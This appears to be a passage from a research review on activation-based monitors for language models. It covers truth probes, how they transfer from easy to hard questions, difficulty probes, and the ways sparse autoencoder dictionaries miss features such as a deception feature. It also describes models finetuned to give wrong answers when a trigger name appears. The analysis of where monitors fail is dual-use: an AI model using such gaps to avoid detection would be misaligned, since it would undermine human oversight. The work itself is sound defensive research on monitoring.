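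Both probes failed here, although Sun, Stolfo and Sachan detected arithmetic errors with over 90% accuracy. The two experiments used different models and problems, but which activations the probe reads may also matter. Averaging over a whole step could blur a signal that is clear at the equals sign. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of each step, which worked slightly worse, but by then the model has already written the result. Reading activations from a better position may therefore help more than using a larger probe.

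### From trivia to word problems

Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly also perform poorly on multi-step mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the activation at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. Their AUROC was 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K word problems, so arithmetic itself was not the obstacle.

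Retraining the probes on GSM8K helped a little, raising their accuracy there from about 50% to 65–67%. Some of the information must therefore lie along a different direction, but much of it may not exist yet, because the model can't reliably predict a mistake in a later step. The choice of layer also explains part of the failure. In Llama-3.3-70B, the trivia probe's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.50 at layer 76 and 0.63 at layer 32.

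A probe's threshold can fail even when its ranking transfers. On simple sums, the same model's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84 but was right only 52% of the time with the threshold from its training data. A probe trained on the sums was right 94% of the time.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven question sets to judge the model's finished answers. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on each other's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only in their own subjects. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six sets did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh, and a combination of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe.

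They also tried raising the threshold to limit mistakes on an unfamiliar task. The most cautious method approved 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of correct ones.

### One direction for truth or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and about the same when the prompt asked for false statements, so that a true one went against the user's expectations. A single linear probe trained on all these kinds of data worked well on all of them.

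This is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' finding that their probes failed on tasks left out of training. When they trained on all seven question sets, their probe came close to the specialised ones. Adding seven separately trained probes worked about as well, so a successful joint probe may be a sum of specialised directions rather than a single direction that the model uses for truth. Ying and colleagues found some support for this when they shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along these kinds of directions. Most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly weakened it.

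Cosine similarity can also make directions look more different than they are in practice. Ying and colleagues weight it by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes appear to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is +0.83, because the activations barely vary in the coordinate where the probes disagree. In the experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between tasks, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Calculating it requires a probe trained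 on the new task, so it can't replace labels for that task.

Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection. Their data vary the kind of truth but not the number of steps. Poulis and colleagues varied the steps but trained each probe on a single task, so neither experiment shows whether a probe trained on facts, counting and arithmetic together would work better on hard statements. Such a probe might do better on five-city counting, where a linear signal exists along another direction, but it would have little signal to use on three-operation arithmetic with the instruction.

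## Probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

People label easy questions more reliably than hard ones, so a monitor for hard tasks will often have to be trained on easy examples. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes trained on easy statements did badly on harder ones that required counting or several arithmetic operations. Probes have done much better in experiments with other kinds of difficulty.

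### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so when the name is Bob, the model labels 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false. They finetuned eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 yes-or-no tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

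The truth and the model's next answer are the same on Alice's prompts, so only Bob's prompts, where the two differ, can show which one a probe has learned to read.

The researchers ranked the questions in each task by difficulty and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. In most arithmetic tasks, a question counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger. Questions about cities counted as harder if the city was smaller, and questions about books if fewer readers had rated the book online. For three language tasks, a question counted as harder if a family of other models did worse on it.

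They tested seven kinds of linear probe. The best was a logistic regression that was given each question twice, once with each possible answer added at the end. They trained a probe at every layer. Probes in late layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, so they chose the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing on the training task. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, they choose the first layer that reaches 0.88. This method needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

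Their score is the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his wrong answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answers.

The best probe, trained on all of Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, recovered 89% of the gap. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, in nearly the same direction as for Alice's questions. Next, the researchers kept Alice's name in the prompt and changed only the difficulty, training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. The probes lost only a little accuracy. Finally, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC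 of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

Giving a probe unlabelled hard questions didn't help. Two of the seven methods use no labels and look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. On Bob's hard questions, they recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% after training on everything, including Bob's hard ones.

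The results also depend on how the models learned to give wrong answers. The main experiments used LoRA, which changes the model only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues finetuned all the weights instead, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. A model that learned to deceive over a long training process might differ more.

### Small amounts of easy training data

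Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much worse a model does on hard questions if its training examples are all easy. They used four question-answering datasets: school science, high-school and college science, trivia that combines several facts, and GSM8K. They measured hardness in seven ways, including grade level, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the results are for Llama-2-70B.

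They trained in three ways. They put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, finetuned the model lightly on 160 examples, or trained a linear head on 160 examples. A linear head is a probe that scores each answer option from the model's activations and picks the highest. For each method they compared easy training data with hard training data and with none:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}},$$

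where each term is accuracy on hard questions. With examples in the prompt, the share was between 70% and 100% on all four datasets.

This supports probes less than it seems to. The paper describes recovery as high across datasets for examples in the prompt and for finetuning, but not for linear heads. There was also little to recover on some datasets. On the high-school and college questions, a linear head trained on a mix of difficulties scored 53%, compared with 48% for the model without any training.

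A comparison at equal labeling cost matters more to overseers. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy labels usually gave linear heads higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. Easy labels can also be better because fewer of them are wrong. On the high-school and college questions, they were the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

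### Is it only rarer facts and larger numbers?

These results may look better than those for counting because harder questions here often involve rarer facts or larger numbers but require the same computation. The table allows a partial test of this explanation. It shows, for each task, how much of the gap between the floor and the ceiling Mallen and colleagues' best probe recovered in Bob's prompts. It leaves out four tasks, three because the floor and ceiling were too close together and one because all its easy questions had the same answer.

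| Task | What makes a question hard | Trained and tested on all difficulties | Trained on easy, tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Smaller city | 91% | 92% |
| Is the review positive? | Other models do badly | 92% | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Other models do badly | 98% | 86% |
| Addition | Larger numbers | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | Larger numbers | 94% | 49% |
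| Multiplication | Larger numbers | 90% | 88% |
| Addition modulo 113 | Larger numbers | 71% | 73% |
| Squaring | Larger number | 80% | 75% |

The hemisphere result is weak evidence that probes still work on rare facts, because the "hard" cities may not have been hard for the models. City size, unlike most of the other measures of difficulty, did not predict how well the models did. Hase and colleagues give better evidence from school science questions, where training on grades 3 to 5 recovered 96% of the gap for grade 8, with a margin of error of 10 points.

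Larger numbers mostly fit the explanation too, but hard subtraction is a large exception. The 49% there corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with a ceiling of 0.90. Bob's name can't be the main problem, since a probe trained on all difficulties recovered 94%. The model seems to represent the answers to hard subtractions along a direction that a probe trained on easy ones doesn't find.

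One possible reason is that larger numbers change the computation. If the two numbers in each problem are drawn independently from the distribution the researchers describe, the smaller one is about 3 or less in the easiest quarter of problems and above about 100 in the hardest quarter. A rough estimate usually gives the first digit of a sum or product, which is enough to catch Bob's mistake, but in a subtraction such as 4,312 − 4,129 = 183, the first digit depends on the exact values.

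One weakness of this score is that a probe can recover most of the gap on a task the model can hardly do. On addition modulo 113, the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but the ceiling was only 0.60, so its AUROC was about 0.57, little better than guessing.

Extra reasoning steps are closer to the kind of difficulty on which the counting probes failed. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, easy examples recovered 72% of the gap when hard trivia questions combined more facts, and 79% when hard GSM8K problems took more steps. Both figures are lower than those for science questions, but their margins of error, 93 and 60 points, are too wide to show whether easy examples help less when problems need more steps. The models also wrote out their reasoning on these two datasets, which may have kept each step as simple as those in the easy examples.

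### Wider gaps in difficulty

Transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grows. When Hase and colleagues tested on college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a much stronger decline. They rated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models, using the same Rasch model as Gjølbye and colleagues. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, finetuned a model on one level and tested it on the others. Models improved most on neighbouring levels. The gains shrank on more distant levels, and sometimes the finetuned model did worse than the original.

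Part of the disagreement comes from how difficulty is measured. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as grade level, had almost no correlation with their ratings of difficulty for models on most datasets. Questions that people find hard therefore include many that are easy for models, which makes transfer from easy to hard questions look better than it is. However, Kordi and colleagues changed all of the model's weights, which can damage its existing abilities, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

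Other work on training models has produced mixed results. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers, and its final average score differed by at most two points between training on GSM8K and training on very hard mathematics.

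### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) challenge probes more directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material. They argue that earlier tests were too favourable because the test questions rarely had a feature that stands out more to the model than truth does.

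In one test, researchers took correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most of the methods tested. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, the easy-to-hard probe followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

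The same kind of probe, trained only on number comparisons, was surprisingly good at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones on Llama 3.1 70B, with an AUROC of 0.87. On the 8B model, its AUROC was only 0.67. The larger model may represent "the answer to this question is yes" in a more general way, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The probe was also overconfident. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, its scores varied almost as much on the opinions as on the mathematics. An overseer therefore could not tell from the score that a question was one the probe could not judge.

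### Reasoning models

None of these probe experiments used a reasoning model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used one in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, but to study a different question. They trained probes to predict, before OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had written anything, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. The model has three settings for how long it reasons, and they trained new probes for each. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer in five attempts was correct.

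| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the information is still present but less linearly separable. Their other results don't consistently support this conclusion. On programming problems, the neural network did worse than the linear probe at every setting. It also did worse at ranking competition problems by how often the model solved them. At high effort, its rank correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

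A simpler explanation is that when the model reasons for longer, more of the outcome is decided after the probe has read the activations. The model also fails on only 8% of problems at high effort, so the probe has few failures to learn from. The researchers trained and tested each probe at the same setting, so the decline is not a failure to transfer from easy questions to hard ones. The decline suggests that a monitor for reasoning models should keep reading activations while the model works.

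### Covering more kinds of conversation

Developers can also try to avoid the transfer problem by generating training data that resemble the conversations the monitor will see. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many such examples a probe needs. Language models wrote labelled conversations for three probes, which detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The conversations for each probe covered four to six kinds, such as medical dialogues or refusals of harmless requests.

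"Difficulty" in the title means the number of examples a probe needs to learn one kind of conversation, not how hard the conversations are for people or for the model.

The table gives results for Gemma-3-27B. The "half-gain size" is the number of examples at which the probe reaches half of its eventual improvement.

| Concept | Examples until improvement levels off | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Half-gain size, one kind | AUROC on kinds not in training |
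|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 110–350 | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Follows the instruction | 350 or more | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

The three probes learned a single kind of conversation at similar speeds, but differed in how well training on one kind transferred to others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation recognised the rest almost perfectly, so adding more kinds helped little. For instruction following, training on unjustified refusals was less helpful for recognising replies that contradict their source, and the training set needed enough examples of each kind. The three concepts ranked in the same order on real conversations, but transfer was lower for all of them, at 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

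The directions for different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts, even though transfer differed greatly between the concepts. This is further evidence that the ordinary angle between two directions predicts poorly whether a probe will transfer.

Checkervarty turns transfer into a rule for planning a dataset. With $K$ kinds of conversation and an average transfer AUROC of $T$, a mixed training set needs about

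$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind. If transfer is perfect, $R$ is 1. If it is no better than guessing, $R$ is $K$, and every kind needs its own examples. For instructions, with six kinds and a transfer of 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured value was about 5. Checkervarty recommends it only as a rough guide, accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Developers could apply the same test to difficulty by treating easy, medium and hard tasks as separate kinds. If a probe trained on easy tasks does well on medium ones, a few medium examples may be enough. If it does badly, more easy examples won't help much. The test still requires correct labels for the medium tasks, and a probe that does well on those could still fail on tasks that nobody can label.

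### Reading difficulty from the activations

Even if a probe can't be trusted on hard inputs, a second probe might detect that an input is hard. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the activations at the end of the prompt. On problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results. On programming problems, also rated by human performance, the best probe reached 0.81.

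If the ratings and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.88 means the probe correctly identifies the harder of two random problems about 85% of the time. The sparsity of the final activation was a far worse guide to difficulty on another set of mathematics problems. Even for models with half a billion parameters, the correlation was over 0.8 on the AMC.

Probes predicted difficulty for language models less accurately than difficulty for humans. On GSM8K, where the ratings came from the performance of many models, the best correlation was 0.58. The problems differed as well as the ratings, which could explain some of the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues later used the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty and still found a large gap. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

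A problem's wording partly predicts its difficulty. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty, probably because some topics and phrases are more common in harder problems. A difficulty probe that relies on these cues could miss a hard problem stated in simple words.

Human difficulty ratings may still be the right measure for an overseer to use. A monitor is trained on examples that people could label, so a high rating suggests that an input lies outside the range of those examples. The rating is a weaker guide to whether the model will fail, particularly for reasoning models. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose, the difficulty that probes predicted for the model itself moved further from the human ratings, while probes could still predict the human ratings about as well.

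A monitor could therefore report two numbers, its usual score and an estimate of how hard the input is. If the estimated difficulty is higher than for nearly all of the monitor's training examples, the developer could send the input to a slower, more thorough check. This would flag many harmless inputs, since a hard question is usually not a sign of misconduct. The difficulty probe also has to work on problems harder than any that people have rated. Developers could test this by training the probe on the easier half of the AMC problems and checking whether it ranks the harder half correctly.

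## Sparse autoencoders on reasoning: what a fixed dictionary leaves out

A dictionary monitor reads the active entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activation, so it misses whatever those entries fail to reconstruct. Many dictionaries also cap the number of active entries. The common TopK design keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero. If a model combines more features in one activation on hard tasks, a cap that suits easy tasks may be too low.

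Suppose an activation is the sum of 80 perpendicular features of equal strength, and a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary entry for each but can use only 50 at a time (k = 50). It drops 30 features, which hold 37.5% of the activation's squared length, or energy. On an easier input with 40 active features, it would lose nothing. The loss is smaller if the features differ in strength. For example, if each has 5% less energy than the one ranked above it, the 30 weakest hold only about 6% of the total.

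Even a 6% loss can make a monitor miss the feature it is meant to detect, because TopK drops the weakest entries regardless of what they represent. If the deception feature ranks 60th out of 80 and TopK keeps fewer than 60, its entry stays at zero. A linear probe along the same direction would still read the feature at full strength.

A cap that is too low during training also distorts the entries themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this on artificial data with an average of 11 active features. With a cap of 11, the dictionary learned the true features exactly. With a cap of 5, every entry was affected, and the dictionary mixed features that tend to occur together. With a cap of 18, many entries were still correct, so a cap that is too high seems to do less damage. Because the experiment changed the cap for the whole dataset, it doesn't show what happens when a cap is right on average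 but too low for a minority of hard inputs.

### Letting the number of entries vary

Some newer designs let the number of active entries vary between inputs. BatchTopK ranks the entries of a whole batch of activations together, so one activation can use more than k entries if another uses fewer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this allows more active entries on complex inputs and fewer on easy ones.

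Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, tie the number directly to complexity. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts from 0 to 10 on aspects such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas, and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the last token's activation. On the small model Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and a neural-network probe did only slightly better (0.74). With $c$ as the predicted rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the number of active entries is

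$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}},$$

where $s$ sets how steeply the number rises. They set the range at 20 to 320 entries.

AdaptiveK reconstructed activations more accurately than seven other designs at the same average number of entries, which suggests that complex texts benefit from extra entries. But its formula assigns more entries to complex texts, so this increase is not a finding about the model.

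In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to predict how many dictionary entries to use for each activation. Training applies a penalty that grows gradually as the average number of entries approaches and passes a target. Images with written text or several objects got the most entries, and images of single objects on plain backgrounds, often birds, got the fewest. For language, the evidence linking the number of entries to complexity consists of selected examples.

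SoftSAE's flexible number of active entries did not improve reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B with a target of 80 entries, SoftSAE explained 87.4% of the variance with an average of 74. TopK explained 88.2% with exactly 80, and BatchTopK explained the same share with 76. These results conflict with those for AdaptiveK, but Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK on only one activation from each of 250,000 texts, so the two experiments are hard to compare. Both experiments report averages over all inputs, which could hide a large gain on a few hard ones.

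### Unfamiliar text and harder problems

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, then added typos to move the text away from the training data without changing its length. Their dictionaries had no cap on the number of active entries. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more distinct entries became active over the course of a text.

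They also combined reconstruction error and unusual entries into one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data, $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which that entry is active. An entry active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 to the score per unit of strength, while one active on half adds nothing. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%. Because the score combines two quantities, we can't tell from this rise how much worse the reconstruction became.

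Typos make text unfamiliar without making the task more complex, but they still made questions harder for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. More dictionary entries also became active as typos increased. Suresh and colleagues consider most of the extra entries spurious because they represent concepts that aren't in the text. A dictionary monitor could therefore raise false alarms on unfamiliar inputs, in addition to missing things.

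In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared three mathematics competition benchmarks, which they classed as easy, medium and hard. They trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 entries on a 7B reasoning model and allowed 20 active entries per token. The strongest entry had almost the same strength at each difficulty level (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9). They conclude that the model's reasoning follows a stable pathway regardless of complexity.

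The cap weakens this conclusion. Because the number of active entries could not grow, any extra complexity would have to appear as a change in which entries were active or as a larger reconstruction error, and the strength of one dominant entry measures neither. Comparing $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 / \lVert x \rVert^2$ at the three levels would test more directly whether the dictionary loses more on hard problems.

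The dictionary entries do contain information about difficulty. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) gave a model dictionary entries and basic facts about mathematics problems to estimate how difficult each problem was. Of the model's 20 most useful inputs, 19 were dictionary entries.

### A theorem about what sparsity removes

A dictionary can also lose complex structure without a cap. Many designs add an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active entries. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse its effect with a simple model of an activation during reasoning:

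$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

The direction $v_1$ is a cue that reliably appears in reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary $W$ contains exactly these directions. The entries' strengths $z$ minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

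Since the directions are perpendicular, each coordinate can be solved separately. The solution moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses little. The rest of the activation consists of $k-1$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of dimensions grows, each coordinate becomes smaller and fewer survive. The theorem gives an upper limit on the energy that remains:

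$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2 \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

The table shows the share of $g$'s energy that remains when $\lambda = 0.4b$. The exact values come from a formula in the proof. The last column shows the share left if the dictionary keeps the 20 largest of these coordinates instead of applying a penalty.

| Dimensions of $g$ | L1 penalty, theorem's limit | L1 penalty, exact value | 20 largest coordinates |
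|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48% | 15% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.2% | 65% |
| 400 | 0.007% | 0.0006% | 28% |

A cue with the same total energy would keep 64% in every row. With the penalty, a dictionary could therefore represent the typical words of reasoning well and almost nothing else about it, even if it contains every direction it needs. The loss is much slower with a cap. For TopK, Ma and colleagues prove only that the remaining share is at most on the order of $K \log k / k$, where $K$ is the cap.

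Real dictionaries don't meet these assumptions. Suresh and colleagues' dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 entries in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the entries can't all be perpendicular. Real reasoning probably doesn't vary evenly in all directions either. If some combinations of directions recur often, training can give each its own entry, so representing it takes no more entries than representing a cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how dictionaries train. It identifies one way dictionaries could fail on complex reasoning, but the percentages don't estimate how much real dictionaries lose.

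### Entries that respond to words

Ma and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries thought to represent reasoning respond to reasoning itself or to the words that accompany it. They compared 1,000 excerpts of written reasoning with 1,000 excerpts of ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 entries whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. Other researchers have used this kind of comparison to identify "reasoning features".

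They then inserted a few of each entry's most activating words into the ordinary text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. Across 22 combinations, this noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the entries. That count is generous because it includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations for 23% to 66% of the entries.

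For 248 of the entries that passed this test, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each entry detects and write counterexamples. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but activated the entry to more than half of its usual maximum. Others paraphrased reasoning so that the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 entries met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

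This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and few classifiers of any kind would pass. Ma and colleagues didn't put plain probes through the same tests, and earlier probes for malicious requests also turned out to rely on trigger words. The results therefore show that an entry's description is not enough to justify using it as a monitor, but not that dictionaries are worse than probes in this respect. Ma and colleagues also tested entries one at a time, so information about reasoning could still be spread over many of them, and a classifier that uses the whole set might find it.

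### Good reconstruction from the wrong entries

Dictionaries can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The paper gave each dictionary 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. It counted a feature as found if some entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

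When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and two other designs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK was the exception and found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict cap, which makes it harder for training to settle on a different set of entries that reconstructs the data about as well.

The number of active features varied between activations in the TopK test. By the binomial formula, about 44% of activations had more than 20 active features, so TopK had to leave some out. It still learned nearly all the right directions. A fixed cap that is right on average may therefore harm a monitor's readings on complex inputs more than it harms the directions the dictionary learns.

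In a more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were common ones. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because misconduct is rare in ordinary text, and so are features that a model uses only on its hardest tasks. A dictionary could score well on reconstruction and have no entry for either. The test is artificial, though, and its 32 features per dimension may be harder to separate than a real model's features.

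Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma and Llama activations while keeping parts of each dictionary fixed at random values. These partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
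| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one version, the partly random dictionary could still learn a lot. Each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could determine up to 36% of the entry's squared length. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that trained dictionaries learn nothing, but a developer can't take a high score on these tests as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's real features.

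Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, explain mathematically why features are harder to recover when many are active. They prove that the best dictionary recovers the true features exactly if almost all of them are inactive at any moment, but not in general. In one of their examples, a model stores three features in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third partly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The dictionary then recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third is missed. If the second feature were active alone, the dictionary would recover it perfectly.

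A plain probe along the second feature's direction would also read 0.2 in this example, because the opposing features have already cancelled in the activation. If hard tasks activate more features at once, some of the resulting errors will affect every monitor that reads a single activation.

### Steering reasoning with dictionary entries

Dictionaries have nevertheless given researchers some control over how models reason. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary with 2,048 entries on a 1.5B reasoning model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems, using only the activation at the end of each step. GPT-5 labelled the steps in which the model rechecked its work (reflection) or switched to another approach (backtracking), and the researchers identified the entries that were most active on those steps.

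They averaged the entries specific to reflection into one direction, then weakened or strengthened the activations along it while the model solved competition problems. Weakening them reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 73.6 and 58.6, and strengthening them raised it to 131.0 and 166.9. The same direction also worked on unfamiliar graduate-level science questions, where reflection steps went from 53.2 down to 45.4 or up to 62.8.

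Zhang and colleagues also searched for entries that made the model more certain of its next word, without labelling any behaviour first. Steering with these entries cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy dropped from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30.

These successes are compatible with the failures that Ma and colleagues found, because a direction could be useful for steering without representing the reasoning itself. A direction that makes the model write "Wait" could also make it recheck its work, since rechecking usually follows that word in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues steered toward confidence, words such as "Wait" did become less common.

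Steering can also make a model perform worse. When Ma and colleagues strengthened each of their top three entries in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed one of the strongest entries in their reasoning model, the model tended to write longer, more repetitive text instead of finishing.

Reflection and backtracking are relatively easy targets for a monitor because they are visible in the chain of thought. An overseer needs activations most for properties that the text doesn't reveal, and success with visible behaviours is only weak evidence that a monitor can detect those properties.

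### Dictionary monitors and plain probes

In principle, a dictionary monitor could transfer to unfamiliar data better or worse than a plain probe. A monitor that reads ten well-chosen entries has ten weights, while a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096, so the monitor is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training examples. But if the dictionary has no entry for the property being monitored, or drops the property on complex inputs, no choice of weights can recover it.

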